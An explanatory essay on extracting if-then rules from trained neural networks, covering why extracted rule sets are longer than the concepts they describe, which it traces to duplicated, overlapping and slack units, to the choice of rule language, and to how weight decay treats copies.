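# Why neural networks implement rules redundantly, and what that means for interpretability

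## Rules, neural networks and three kinds of redundancy

A neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic units. It gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from written instructions, and the result of training is a long list of numbers. Rule extraction is the attempt to turn those numbers into explicit if-then rules that imitate the network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained predictors of all sorts.

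The cleanest way to test such a method is on a yes-or-no function that the experimenter chose beforehand, because the result can be compared with a known answer. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) trained networks on twenty such functions, with every possible input in the training data, until the networks made no errors. One of the functions is yes if x1, x3 and x5 are all on, or if x2 is on while x0, x3, x4 and x5 are all off. That function fits on one line, but the rule set extracted from the network has seventeen rules, chained through eight definitions.

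The extracted model is correct, because substituting its definitions into one another gives exactly the original line. But where that line has the condition "x5 is on", the model has nine combinations of inputs spread over two neurons. It takes some algebra to see that when x1 and x3 are on, the nine together reduce to "x5 is on".

Extraction doesn't always produce excess rules. For the simplest test functions in *NeuroRule* (2017), the rules extracted from a pruned network (one with unneeded connections removed) were the same as the original functions. So the excess in other cases needs explaining. The network may contain more machinery than the function requires, or if-then rules may be a clumsy way to describe what the network does.

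### Concepts and rule sets

A much smaller function is "x1 and x2, or not x3". It is an example of a concept, a function that assigns yes or no to every combination of inputs. With three inputs there are eight combinations, and this concept assigns yes to five: the four where x3 is off, and the one where all three inputs are on.

A literal is an input or its negation, so x1 and "not x3" are both literals. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs of literals, and each AND counts as one rule. The example is already in this form, with two rules ("x1 and x2" and "not x3") and three literals. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) measures a formula's size by its number of ANDs and its total number of literals.

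The same concept can have many formulas of different sizes, though. An equally correct version of the example has five rules, one for each input that gets a yes, and fifteen literals in all. Calling a concept "simple" means that its shortest formula is small, but finding that formula takes a lot of computation for larger concepts. ESPRESSO, the standard program for this task, usually finds a compact formula but does not guarantee the smallest.

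Both versions are also flat rule sets, meaning that each rule leads straight from the inputs to the answer. A structured rule set defines intermediate concepts and uses them in later rules. A structured version of the example could be: h if x1 and x2; yes if h; yes if not x3. This takes three rules instead of two, but structure can reduce the number of rules when later rules build on the intermediate concepts. For example, checking whether an odd number of five inputs are on takes sixteen flat rules but only eight structured ones. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020) give these counts in *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets* and see the layers of a neural network as the counterpart of such intermediate concepts.

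The last term, fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy instead compares the rules with the true answers, so the two are equal when the network makes no errors. Suppose a network computes the example perfectly and an extraction method returns only "not x3". That single literal agrees with the network on seven of the eight inputs, a fidelity of 87.5 per cent, and fails only when all three variables are on. This small case is easy to check by hand, but *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that most versions of the general problem, deciding whether given rules hold for a given network, are co-NP-complete. This means that no method can solve them efficiently in every case unless P equals NP, so researchers usually estimate fidelity on a sample of inputs.

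### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. In the classical version, it then compares the sum with another number, the bias, and gives an output near 1 if the sum is larger and near 0 if it isn't. A layer is a group of neurons that all take their inputs from the same source, either the network's inputs or the previous layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

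With inputs of 0 and 1, such a neuron can do logic. If x1 and x2 each have a weight of 1, a neuron with a bias of 1.5 is on only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. With a bias of 0.5, it is on when at least one input is 1, which is OR. With n inputs of weight 1 and a bias of m − ½, the neuron is on when at least m of the n inputs are 1. AND is the case where m equals n, and OR is the case where m is 1. Negative weights implement NOT.

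Towell and Shavlik (1993) built an extraction method on this observation in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. In their example, a neuron is on when at least three of B, C, D and "not E" hold. A method that looks only for ANDs has to report four rules, one for each way of choosing three of the four conditions, so all of the redundancy comes from the language the rules are written in rather than from the neuron.

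The concept "x1 and x2, or not x3" also fits in one neuron of this type, with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of −½. If x3 is off, the weighted sum is always at least zero, which is above the threshold. If x3 is on, the sum reaches zero only when x1 and x2 are both on.

Most current networks replace the threshold with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the weighted sum plus a constant if that is positive, and zero otherwise. ReLUs can still compute logic. For example, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is exactly AND, and Ghoukasian and Kratsios compile AND, OR and exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both") into small ReLU networks with no error. But a ReLU neuron can also take more than two values. Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, trained ordinary networks to complete truth tables and found that only about 10 per cent of the hidden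 neurons took no more than two values across all inputs, so the rest could not be true-or-false gates under any relabelling of their outputs.

They take this as a reason to doubt that the networks reason, but it seems weaker than it first appears. Let s = x1 + x2 − 2·x3. The neurons max(0, s + 1) and max(0, s) take four and three different values respectively, so neither is a rule on its own, but the first minus the second equals the example concept on all eight inputs.

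### Duplication, overlap and slack

People use "redundancy" for several situations that need different tests. The example concept is small enough that we can build each of them by hand. We start from a network with no redundant parts. One neuron computes h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is "x1 and x2". Another computes max(0, x3 − h), and the output is 1 minus that value. An output above ½ counts as yes.

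**Duplication** means that several units compute the same thing. Suppose we add a second copy of h, and each copy enters the next neuron with half the original weight. The network's answers stay the same. Duplication is visible in the activations (the values the neurons take), because the two copies match on every input. But deleting one copy changes the answer when all three inputs are on, because the output falls from 1 to ½, which no longer counts as yes. To remove a copy safely, its outgoing weight has to be added to the other copy's. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, defines this precisely for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth S-shaped activation function. Two units are duplicates if they have the same incoming weight and bias (or the same with the signs flipped), and his procedure merges them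 by adding or subtracting their outgoing weights.

**Overlap** means that different rules or mechanisms give the same answer on many inputs. Suppose one threshold neuron computes "at least two of 'x1', 'x2' and 'not x3' are true", another computes "not x3", and the output is yes if either neuron is on. This network also computes the example concept.

| x1, x2, x3 | Concept | At least two of x1, x2, not x3 | Not x3 |
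|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | off | on |
| 0, 1, 0 | yes | on | on |
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | on | on |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | on | on |
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | on | off |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | off | off |
| 0, 1, 1 | no | off | off |
| 1, 0, 1 | no | off | off |

The neurons agree on six of the eight inputs, and either neuron alone would be enough on three of the five yes-inputs. Deleting either neuron makes one answer wrong, and deleting both makes the answers to all five yes-inputs wrong. The signs of overlap are therefore that the neurons disagree on particular inputs and that deleting one causes errors only on those inputs. Overlap also increases the number of rules. Written as ANDs, the first neuron needs three rules and the second needs one, so reading the network neuron by neuron gives four rules for a concept that needs two.

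Biologists make the same distinction in different terms. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in living systems, uses "redundancy" for identical parts with identical functions and "degeneracy" for parts whose functions only partly overlap. *Networked buffering* adds that degenerate parts respond differently under some conditions, which is an observable difference from redundant parts.

**Slack** means that we can remove units or weights with no measured loss. Suppose the network with no waste gains a neuron for "x2 and x3", whose output enters the final sum with a weight of 0.1. The neuron shifts some outputs by 0.1 but changes no answer. It isn't a duplicate, because its activations match no other neuron's. We can test for slack by ablation, which means switching the neuron off and counting the answers that change.

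That count depends on which inputs the test includes. If it omits the case where all three inputs are on, even the neuron h looks like slack, because the concept is just "not x3" on the other seven inputs.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) proves, with constructions much like these, that slack and duplication can occur together or separately. It also measures both in trained image classifiers, using random ablation for slack and correlations between activations for duplication. Its definition of a redundant unit includes any unit whose activity is a weighted sum of other units' activities, not just exact copies. In networks that differed only in width and in their random starting weights, much of the extra width became removable units when the weights were drawn one way, and correlated units when they were drawn another way. Accuracy held up as width increased in both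 cases. The ablation test alone would have missed most of the redundancy in the second set of networks.

### A simple function and a simple implementation

We now have half a dozen networks that compute the example concept, the smallest of which is a single threshold neuron, and we could keep adding copies until a network had thousands of neurons without changing the function. The function's simplicity depends only on its table of answers and the language used to describe it, whereas an implementation's simplicity depends on the weights, including how many neurons there are and whether the network computes each piece once or several times. We can therefore infer from a short formula that a small network could exist, but not how large the trained network is.

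For the networks he studies, Farrugia-Roberts links the two by defining a network's rank as the smallest number of hidden units that could implement the same function. Any units beyond the rank are strictly redundant. By this definition, almost no setting of the weights has any redundancy, because exact copies and exact zeros are infinitely rare among all possible settings, though he suspects that training favours the exceptions. In practice people look for near-copies and near-zeros, so how much redundancy they find depends on the tolerance they choose.

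*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one picture shows its output for every possible input. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Another, with the same layout but random starting weights, was conventionally trained to draw the same skull. The two pictures are effectively identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and stays, and changing one weight may alter something recognisable, such as the height of the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the final layer, and changing a weight smears the picture. The comparison covers three Picbreeder images. That is enough to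 show that perfect outputs do not determine a network's internal structure, but it is thin support for the broader hypothesis that conventional training tends to split one concept into several disconnected mechanisms.

This matters for interpretability because an explanation of a network has to be both faithful to the network and much shorter than it. The full list of weights is perfectly faithful but no shorter than the network. The rule "not x3" is as short as a rule can be, but it is wrong on one input in eight. Towell and Shavlik already described the problem as keeping errors down "without simply rewriting the network as a set of rules".

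In the crowdsourced experiments in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), people showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of four subject areas they found longer ones more plausible. But the participants were judging whether a rule sounded right. Someone who wants to check a rule set against a network, or use it to predict what the network will do, still has to work through every line.

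Faithfulness can also refer to either a network's answers or its parts. The formula "x1 and x2, or not x3" fully describes the answers of the overlapping network in the table, with a fidelity of 100 per cent. But it is misleading as a description of the network's parts, because no neuron computes "x1 and x2". A reader who trusted the formula would expect the network to fail without its "not x3" neuron on all three inputs where x3 is off and x1 and x2 are not both on, but it still gets two of them right.

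## How rules are extracted, and why they outnumber the concept

Methods for extracting rules fall into two main families. Pedagogical methods use only the network's outputs. They run many inputs through the network, record the outputs, and train an ordinary rule learner on the resulting pairs. Decompositional methods also use the weights or activations inside the network. They extract rules for individual neurons or layers, then combine these into rules for the whole network.

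Only a decompositional method can detect redundancy among a network's parts. A pedagogical method uses only the table of inputs and outputs, so it returns the same rules for two networks that give the same answers, even if one has ten times as many neurons. If it has the complete table and still returns more rules than the concept needs, the extra rules must come from the rule learner or the rule language. With a decompositional method, they can also come from the network, so its rule counts are more informative but harder to interpret.

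Pedagogical methods also have no information about the network beyond the inputs they tried. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) tested a simple version of TREPAN, a pedagogical method that fits a decision tree to a network's answers. On a data set about whether cars are acceptable to buyers, the tree gave the same answer as the network in 95.1 per cent of test cases, but in only 38.5 per cent of the cases that the network got wrong. The second figure is rough, because the percentages suggest that there were only about thirteen such cases. Still, the tree would have been little help in finding out why the network makes mistakes.

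### DeepRED, layer by layer

The seventeen-rule example at the start of the previous section came from DeepRED, a decompositional method that Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published in 2016. It extends an older method, CRED, from networks with one hidden layer to networks with many. Both methods rely on decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions. Each path from the first question to a final answer is an AND of conditions, so the paths that end in yes together make a DNF. A standard program, C4.5, grows a tree by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates the yes-cases from the no-cases.

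DeepRED extracts rules one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. It first runs the training inputs through the network and records the activation of every neuron. C4.5 then grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer, using tests such as "is neuron 2 above 0.5?". DeepRED turns this tree into rules. For each condition in those rules, C4.5 grows a new tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds. This continues until the conditions refer only to inputs.

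The rule set now defines every condition on a neuron. In the last step, DeepRED substitutes these definitions into one another, one layer at a time, until only inputs remain. As it goes, it deletes rules that can never apply, such as one that requires an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2. It also deletes redundant conditions, such as "above 0.4" in a rule that already requires "above 0.5".

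González and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small network that computes "x0 or x1". Its output is yes if neuron A is low or neuron B is high. Neuron B is high whenever x0 is on, but neuron A is low only when x0 is off and x1 is on. Substituting these conditions into the output rule gives "x0 is off and x1 is on, or x0 is on". A final simplification removes "x0 is off" because it makes no difference to the answer. A third neuron has the same activation on every input and never appears in the rules.

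The simplification is easy in this example, but in larger networks substitution can multiply the rules faster than simplification removes them. If a rule has three conditions and each condition has five rules of its own, writing it out in terms of the inputs gives up to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ANDs. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* describes earlier decompositional methods as either restricted to one layer or intractable as the network or the data grows, and proposes a faster algorithm, ECLAIRE.

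### Twenty functions and two kinds of retraining

González and colleagues ran DeepRED, with an extra clean-up step, on their networks for the twenty functions from the previous section, which have six to fourteen variables. They made nineteen of the functions by joining random groups of literals with alternating ANDs and ORs, and simplified them with ESPRESSO. The twentieth was the parity of eight inputs, which is whether an odd or even number of them are on. Each network had three hidden layers, with 12, 7 and 2 neurons for a function of six variables. The activation function was the hyperbolic tangent, which gives values between −1 and 1.

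The researchers extracted rules from each network before and after retraining it. One kind of retraining was pruning, which removes a connection, trains the network again, and makes the removal permanent if accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the original. The procedure tries each connection once, starting where few neighbouring connections have been removed, so that the removals spread across the network.

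The other kind, polarisation, pushes activations to their extremes. It adds a penalty to the training objective unless a neuron's average absolute activation is near 0.99, so most neurons end up close to −1 or 1. The penalty grows in steps until accuracy drops, and the procedure then restores the weights from before the drop. The idea is that a rule treats a neuron as either on or off, which loses less information if the neuron has no middle values.

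Pruning left far fewer and shorter rules between layers. It did not noticeably change how accurately the final rules reproduced the concepts, as long as C4.5 could cut each neuron's range anywhere. But when González and colleagues allowed only a cut at zero, accuracy fell clearly in networks pruned without polarising. Their explanation is that pruning concentrates the logic in the remaining neurons, so that a single neuron makes several distinctions at different levels of activation. When they polarised the networks first, they could remove far fewer connections, but a cut at zero was then enough, and the rules were not significantly more complex.

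A network with fewer connections doesn't necessarily have simpler neurons. Some of the complexity moves from the number of neurons to the number of levels per neuron, so counting rules or neurons measures only part of it.

They also tested whether the hidden layers helped the rules classify inputs that the extraction had not used. They gave DeepRED 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the inputs and scored its rules on the rest. For unpruned networks, the rules did no better than those from running C4.5 directly on the inputs and answers, although the networks classified every input correctly. For pruned networks, DeepRED's rules did better than C4.5's at all three levels, and with 25 per cent of the inputs they did better on 16 of the 20 functions. This suggests that, besides simplifying the rules, pruning changes the hidden layers so that they carry information about the concept that a decision tree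 can use.

Parity, the problem that had motivated the work, was the exception. Zilke and colleagues had built a parity network by hand, with layers that narrow from eight neurons to four and then two, and had used 150 of the 256 possible inputs for extraction. DeepRED recovered the correct formula, and the intermediate rules exactly matched the steps built into the network. González and colleagues could not repeat this with trained, fully connected networks of the same layout. The extracted rules were right on at most half of the unseen inputs, and they got worse with more data. Retraining helped only slightly.

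More data makes the rules worse because it gives inputs more close neighbours. In a parity function, changing any one variable changes the answer, so a rule that generalises from an input's closest neighbours gets that input wrong. *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks* (González, 2017), the thesis behind this work, considers the smallest case, in which the data contain three of the four inputs of a two-variable parity function: 00 (no), 01 (yes) and 10 (yes). C4.5 can grow two different trees from these, depending on which variable it tests first. Both trees give yes for the missing input 11, but the correct answer is no.

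The same reasoning explains why the hand-built network was easy. A neuron that combines two values has only four cases, and a sample of 150 inputs almost certainly includes all of them. A trained neuron that depends on all eight inputs has 256 cases, so C4.5 has to infer the ones missing from the sample. The failure on parity is therefore mostly a failure to fill in missing data, and is only weak evidence about how tidily the trained networks compute parity.

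### How 35 literals reduce to eight

The previous section began with the concept "x1, x3 and x5 are on, or x2 is on while x0, x3, x4 and x5 are off". González and colleagues print the full rule sets for this concept from the untouched network and from the polarised and pruned one. The sizes below count only rules whose conditions are inputs, not the rules that link one layer to the next.

| | Rules | Literals |
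|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 2 | 8 |
| Rules from the untouched network | 11 | 35 |
| Rules from the polarised and pruned network | 5 | 8 |

The rules for the untouched network use four of the twelve neurons in the first hidden layer. One matches the second half of the concept exactly, with a single rule of five literals. Another matches "x1 and x3". The other two, neurons 7 and 8, have nine rules with 28 literals in total, which together stand in for one literal, x5.

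To see this, we can write out the rules for the two neurons. The answer is yes if x1 and x3 are on and either neuron meets its condition:

- **Neuron 7:** "not x0, x3, x5", or "x2, x3, x5", or "not x1, x2, x4, x5", or "not x0, x2, not x3", or "x3, x4, x5".
- **Neuron 8:** "x4, x5", or "x1, not x2, x5", or "x1, not x2, not x3, x4", or "x1, not x3, x5".

Since x1 and x3 are on, any rule that contains "not x1" or "not x3" can't apply. That removes two rules from each neuron. Neuron 7's remaining rules amount to "x5, and at least one of x2, x4 and not x0", and neuron 8's to "x5, and at least one of x4 and not x2". Both neurons require x5. If x2 is on, neuron 7 requires nothing else, and if x2 is off, neuron 8 requires nothing else. Together, the two neurons therefore cover every case in which x5 is on, and no others.

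Two of the nine rules, "x2, x3, x5" and "x1, not x2, x5", would have been enough. Of the other seven, four can never apply here and three only repeat cases that these two cover. This is overlap in the sense of the previous section. Of the eight inputs where x1, x3 and x5 are all on, neuron 7's condition holds on seven, neuron 8's holds on six, and both hold on five, so neither neuron is enough by itself.

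Part of this excess comes from the network's weights. When the same extraction method is applied to the same concept after retraining, it finds that neuron 8 simply matches x5. The shorter rule set still doesn't show that a single neuron in the second layer now handles both halves of the concept. Its activation is below −0.99 for one half, above 0.88 for the other, and in between when the answer is no, so even a polarised network can have a neuron with three meaningful levels.

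Another part comes from DeepRED itself, which describes neurons 7 and 8 on all 64 inputs, although the final answer depends on them only for the 16 inputs where x1 and x3 are on. The extra clean-up step doesn't solve this, because it deletes or merges rules only if this raises accuracy, and removing a correct but unnecessary rule doesn't change accuracy. If we substitute until the rules mention only the inputs, then delete impossible and repeated ANDs, five rules with 21 literals remain. A program such as ESPRESSO could reduce these further, since they are logically equivalent to the concept's own two rules.

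The five rules printed for neuron 7 can't describe it exactly. Under these rules, turning x3 on switches the condition from true to false when x0 and x5 are off and x2 is on, but from false to true when x0, x4 and x5 are on and x2 is off. A neuron in the first layer computes one weighted sum, in which x3 has one weight, so turning x3 on always moves its activation in the same direction. The rules must therefore be wrong for at least one combination of inputs. The rule that causes the conflict requires x3 to be off, so it never affects the final answer.

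### Excess that comes from the rule language

Some concepts have a long DNF no matter what computes them. For example, one threshold neuron can compute the majority of eleven variables, which is yes when at least six are on. A DNF for the same concept needs a separate AND for each of the 462 ways to choose six variables out of eleven, with 2,772 literals in total. An AND that covers an input with exactly six variables on has to include all six, because otherwise it would still hold after an omitted one was switched off, when the answer should be no. Each AND therefore covers only one such input, so all 462 are needed.

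An M-of-N rule, which is true when at least M of N listed conditions hold, expresses the same concept in one line, as "at least 6 of these 11". But a short rule can still be hard to understand. *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (Odense, 2019) gives the example of a 37-of-106 rule, which it considers unlikely to be one people can follow. The DNF of that rule would have more than 10²⁸ ANDs.

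Towell and Shavlik compared the two languages on networks that recognise features of DNA. One task was to find promoters, the short sequences where the reading of a gene begins. A method called SUBSET, which searches for combinations of weights large enough to switch a neuron on, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. Their own method, MofN, sorts a neuron's connections into groups with similar weights and gives every connection the average weight of its group. It then drops groups that make no difference, retrains the biases, and writes an M-of-N rule for each neuron. They print only nine promoter rules from this method, although several still contain numerical weights.

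The shorter rule sets were also more faithful. On the training examples for promoters, MofN's rules matched the network's answer 99 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for SUBSET's. This makes sense if many neurons count conditions, because SUBSET then has to spell out each count as a long list of rules and leave some out to keep the list manageable. But on the examples that the network got wrong, MofN's rules matched its answer only 10 per cent of the time, so the simplification had removed much of what was peculiar to the network.

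A concept of the form "exactly two of these six conditions" shows the same effect on a small scale. In DNF it takes 15 ANDs of six literals each, one for each pair of conditions that can hold while the other four don't. Towell and Shavlik write it as one rule with two clauses: at least two hold, and it is not the case that at least three do.

M-of-N rules don't help with parity. In *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, Beck and Fürnkranz (2021) write out the sixteen flat rules and the eight structured ones for five inputs, to show why learners should look for structured rules. Each flat rule must mention all five inputs, because changing any input changes the answer, so the flat version has 80 literals. The structured version first defines a concept for whether x4 and x5 are equal, then adds x3, x2 and x1 in turn, each time combining the new input with the previous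 result. Each step takes two rules with two conditions each. In general, n inputs need 2ⁿ⁻¹ flat rules or 2(n − 1) structured ones, which for eight inputs is 128 against 14.

A smaller restriction can also add rules. *NN2Rules* always fixes the inputs in a set order, so a rule can mention the third input only if it also mentions the first two. For the concept "x1 and x2, or not x3", this turns two rules into four: one for x1 and x2 both on, and one for each of the other three combinations of x1 and x2, with x3 off. If x3 came first in the order, two rules would be enough. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that their ordering breaks up rules in this way, but they accept this because the ordering makes the rules for different neurons much faster to combine.

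With continuous inputs, the number of extra rules has no upper limit. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun studied a network that models a five-joint robot arm and extracted rules about which positions are safe and which would drive the arm into the table. Each rule gives a range for some of the joint angles. His method starts from one position, widens the ranges a little at a time, and uses linear programming to prove at each step that the network gives the same answer for every position inside them.

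The first ten rules covered 30.2 per cent of all positions, the first thousand 61.6 per cent, and ten thousand 84.4 per cent. Thrun had proved all of these rules correct, so sampling errors can't explain why so many were needed. A rule made of ranges describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and no finite number of boxes fills a curved region completely. Thrun doubted that every network would have a compact and accurate rule set, and wrote that networks "are their own best description".

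That may be too strong, since a different language can sometimes make the description much shorter, though not always. Odense searched for M-of-N rules in every layer of several deep networks, with a setting that controlled the rules' complexity. In general, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate, so the earlier layers aren't just doing simple counting that looks complicated in DNF.

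### Rules for inputs that never occur

Lal and Mithal illustrate another source of excess rules. They trained small networks, with hidden layers of six and three neurons, on four standard data sets. For each network, their method extracted a complete set of rules for when it outputs yes, and these rules matched the network's output on every possible input. They also counted how many of the rules applied to at least one training example.

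| Data set | Possible inputs | Different yes-examples in training data | All extracted rules | Rules that match a training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

For the income data, about 96 per cent of the rules match no training example, and the full set is seven times longer than a plain list of the yes-examples that the network trained on. The 553 rules that match at least one training example are enough to give the network's answer in 99.2 per cent of test cases. The other 12,249 rules describe real behaviour of the network, but mainly on combinations of attributes, such as age and occupation, that may never occur. Nothing in training pushed the network to treat such combinations in an orderly way.

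A long rule set is also probably not a sign of spare neurons. A network with nine hidden neurons has little room for duplicates, but it still produced 12,802 rules.

One option is to extract rules only from realistic inputs. In one comparison of TREPAN variants that González and colleagues cite, the version that generated no extra examples did best. But on the nursery data, the shorter rule set had a fidelity of 98.5 per cent on all the test cases and only 53.1 per cent on the network's errors. With parity, using a sample did more harm than good. An extraction method that covers every input produces rules for behaviour that nobody needs to know about, while one that uses a sample has to extrapolate to the rest. Tests on small Boolean functions can avoid this choice by using every input, as González and colleagues did for the rule sets in the table above, so unrealistic inputs can't explain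 the extra rules in those sets.

### Recurrent networks and automata

In all of these cases, it's hard to know whether a rule set is long because the simplification was weak. This problem doesn't arise with recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. It can naturally be described as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. To extract one, researchers divide the space of hidden states into regions, treat each region as a state of the automaton, and record which region follows which.

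Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. An automaton can do this with two states. But if the network's hidden state also depends on whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1, the activations will form four clusters, and the extracted automaton will have four states. Minimisation merges any two states that give the same output now and after every possible continuation. Here it merges the states that differ only in the last symbol, which leaves two.

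Automata of this kind have a unique smallest version, apart from the names of the states, and standard algorithms find it quickly. We can therefore be sure of removing all the excess from an automaton. By contrast, a concept can have several shortest DNF formulas, and finding even one takes a lot of computation. Minimising an automaton doesn't show where the excess came from, though. In the example, the network really does have different hidden states after a 0 and after a 1, but dividing the same space into smaller regions could give eight or sixteen states from the same network. The minimised automaton describes only the function, and the number of states before minimisation depends on both the network and the choice of regions.

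### Checking an extracted rule

Anyone who simplifies a rule set needs to check that it still fits the network. With six on-or-off inputs this is easy, because there are only 64 cases to run, but with fifty there are about 10¹⁵. Wurm proved that most versions of this checking problem are co-NP-complete.

The argument starts from the well-known hard problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables meets every condition in a long list, where each condition has a form like "x1 or not x4 or x7". Wurm shows how to turn any such list into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if the input meets every condition. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds for this network exactly when no setting meets all of the conditions. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve the original problem, which most computer scientists believe has no fast general solution.

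Showing that a rule is wrong can be much easier than proving it right, given the right information. Once we know which ReLUs are active at a counterexample and which conditions it meets, the network reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities that can be solved quickly. Proving a rule is hard because we have to rule out every possible counterexample. The result is about the worst case, so particular networks may be easy to check. Thrun proved thousands of rules for his robot arm, although his check is conservative and can fail to confirm a true rule.

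Checking M-of-N rules falls into the same complexity class as checking ordinary ones, so the more compact language doesn't make checking harder in this sense. The shorter rule set may therefore be the better choice even for someone who only wants to verify it. Wurm also proves that deciding whether a set of rules contradicts itself, or whether it determines the output for every input, is at least as hard as checking the rules.

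For networks with continuous inputs, he proves the stronger result that no finite set of such rules can fully determine what a ReLU network computes, unless the network's output is constant. He finds a small box of inputs that none of the rules can tell apart, and changes the network's output slightly inside it. The result is about exact numerical outputs, so it doesn't apply to yes-or-no concepts with a finite number of inputs. Those always have a complete set of rules, even if it is just a table of all the answers.

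### What a rule count measures

If a rule set matches a network on every input, its length gives an upper limit on the concept's complexity in that language, but not a lower one. The 35 literals in the example above describe a concept that needs only eight, and nothing in the rule set itself indicates that it could be so much shorter.

The length of the rule set also doesn't measure how many neurons a network could do without. In the previous section's example network with duplication, C4.5 would split on one copy of the neuron for "x1 and x2". The other copy would then separate nothing further, so it would never appear in the rules. The idle neuron in the network with slack wouldn't appear either, because C4.5 can already predict the answer without it. Only the overlapping network would have a longer rule set, with four rules instead of two. DeepRED's rule counts can therefore reflect overlap,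 but they largely don't reflect duplication or slack.

The same applies to the trained network with the 35 literals. Its rules include four of the twelve first-layer neurons. The other eight might be copies of those four, do nothing, or make small contributions that matter only in combination, and the rule set would look the same in each case.

Rule counts are most useful for comparing networks that compute the same concept, when the extraction method and inputs are also the same. A difference in the counts then can't be due to the rule language or the concept. The retraining experiments by González and colleagues are therefore better evidence about networks than the much larger counts from *NN2Rules*. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce weights with a longer description than the concept requires, even when further training could reach weights with a shorter one.

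## Why training produces duplicate and overlapping units

The experiments in the previous section showed that retraining can reach weights with a shorter description. Why does ordinary training stop at weights with a longer one?

Training produces duplicate and overlapping units partly because the loss function doesn't penalize them. A loss function turns the network's errors on the training examples into a single number. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that number, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Neither the number of neurons nor the number of rules needed to describe them appears in the loss, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if one of them computes everything three times.

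Many training set-ups use weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss equal to the sum of the squared weights times a small constant. In a ReLU network, this penalty doesn't remove duplicate neurons, even though a second copy of a neuron brings more weights with it.

### Why weight decay does not merge copies

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons multiplies each neuron's value by an output weight and adds up the results. It is usually called a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. A neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weight a contributes a · max(0, w·x + b) to the output, where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs x.

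Now replace this neuron with k copies, and multiply every number in each copy by 1/√k. Scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so each copy contributes

(a/√k) · max(0, (w·x + b)/√k) = (a/k) · max(0, w·x + b).

The k contributions add up to the original one, so the output stays the same. The penalty stays the same too, because each copy has 1/k of the original squares:

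k · (a²/k + |w|²/k + b²/k) = a² + |w|² + b².

For example, the neuron for "x1 and x2" has input weights of 1 and 1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 1, and the squares of these numbers add up to 4. If we replace it with four copies and halve every number, each copy contributes a quarter of the original output and its squares add up to 1, so the total is still 4. The copies can also be unequal. A copy that supplies a share p of the output has its numbers scaled by √p, and the total penalty is the same for any set of shares that add up to 1.

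The duplicated network in the first section had a higher penalty because each copy kept its full input weights and only the output weights were halved. But training with weight decay corrects this imbalance. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* that for each neuron, the difference between a² and |w|² + b² shrinks exponentially during training.

This result holds whether or not the penalty includes the biases, because they shrink in the same proportion as the input weights. If the penalty is instead on the absolute values of the weights, each copy has 1/√k of the original penalty, so k copies have √k times as much in total. For the "x1 and x2" neuron, four copies raise the penalty from 4 to 8, so this penalty pushes training toward merging them.

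In deeper ReLU networks, splitting a single neuron still leaves the squared penalty unchanged, but copying a whole chain of neurons can increase it. Suppose a computation passes through two hidden neurons in a row, with three weights of equal size and no biases. If k separate chains each supply 1/k of the output, each weight shrinks only by a factor of the cube root of k, and the total penalty grows by that same factor, so eight chains double it. If every copy in the first layer instead feeds every copy in the second, the penalty doesn't grow. Weight decay therefore discourages separate pathways through a deep network, but not copies that are fully connected from one layer to the next.

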